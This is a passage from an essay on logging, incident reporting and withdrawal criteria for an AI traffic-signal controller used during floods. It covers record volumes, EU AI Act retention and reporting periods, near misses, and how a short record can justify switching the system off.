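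Logging makes the later steps possible. For every decision, the system should record the readings it received, which of them were missing or repaired, the software version, the phase it proposed and the phase the cabinet showed. It should also record when each closure notice arrived and when the signals responded. Twelve junctions with a decision every ten seconds produce 103,680 records a day. At one kilobyte each, that is about 38 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. A copy has to be kept outside the district because flooding may submerge the cabinets that hold the most useful records.

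The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for floods, which may come years apart. With a permanent archive, engineers can run each new version of the software on every recorded flood and compare its decisions with those of earlier versions.

Under the Act, providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but within ten days after a death and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules would not cover many of the most useful events. If the controller sends thirty cars towards a flooded underpass and they all turn round safely, the provider may have nothing to report. A city should still record this as a failure and share it with other cities that use the same software. Because floods are rare, near misses may be the main source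 of evidence.

The city also has to decide in advance what would make it withdraw the controller. Some events should turn it off at once, such as a green light into a road marked as closed, a fallback that doesn't start, or an ambulance delayed by a failed priority request. Others need a threshold. If the safety case is based on one switch to the fallback a month and the controller switches once a week, the case's assumptions are wrong even though every switch worked.

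A short record is far more useful for withdrawing a controller than for approving it. Five floods without a failure can't establish a failure rate below 1%. But if the rate were 1%, the chance of any failure in five floods would be 4.9%, so a single failure would be good reason to doubt that the rate is that low. The city should then turn off every copy of that version, including those in districts without failures, until engineers have found the cause and rewritten the part of the safety case that did not account for it.
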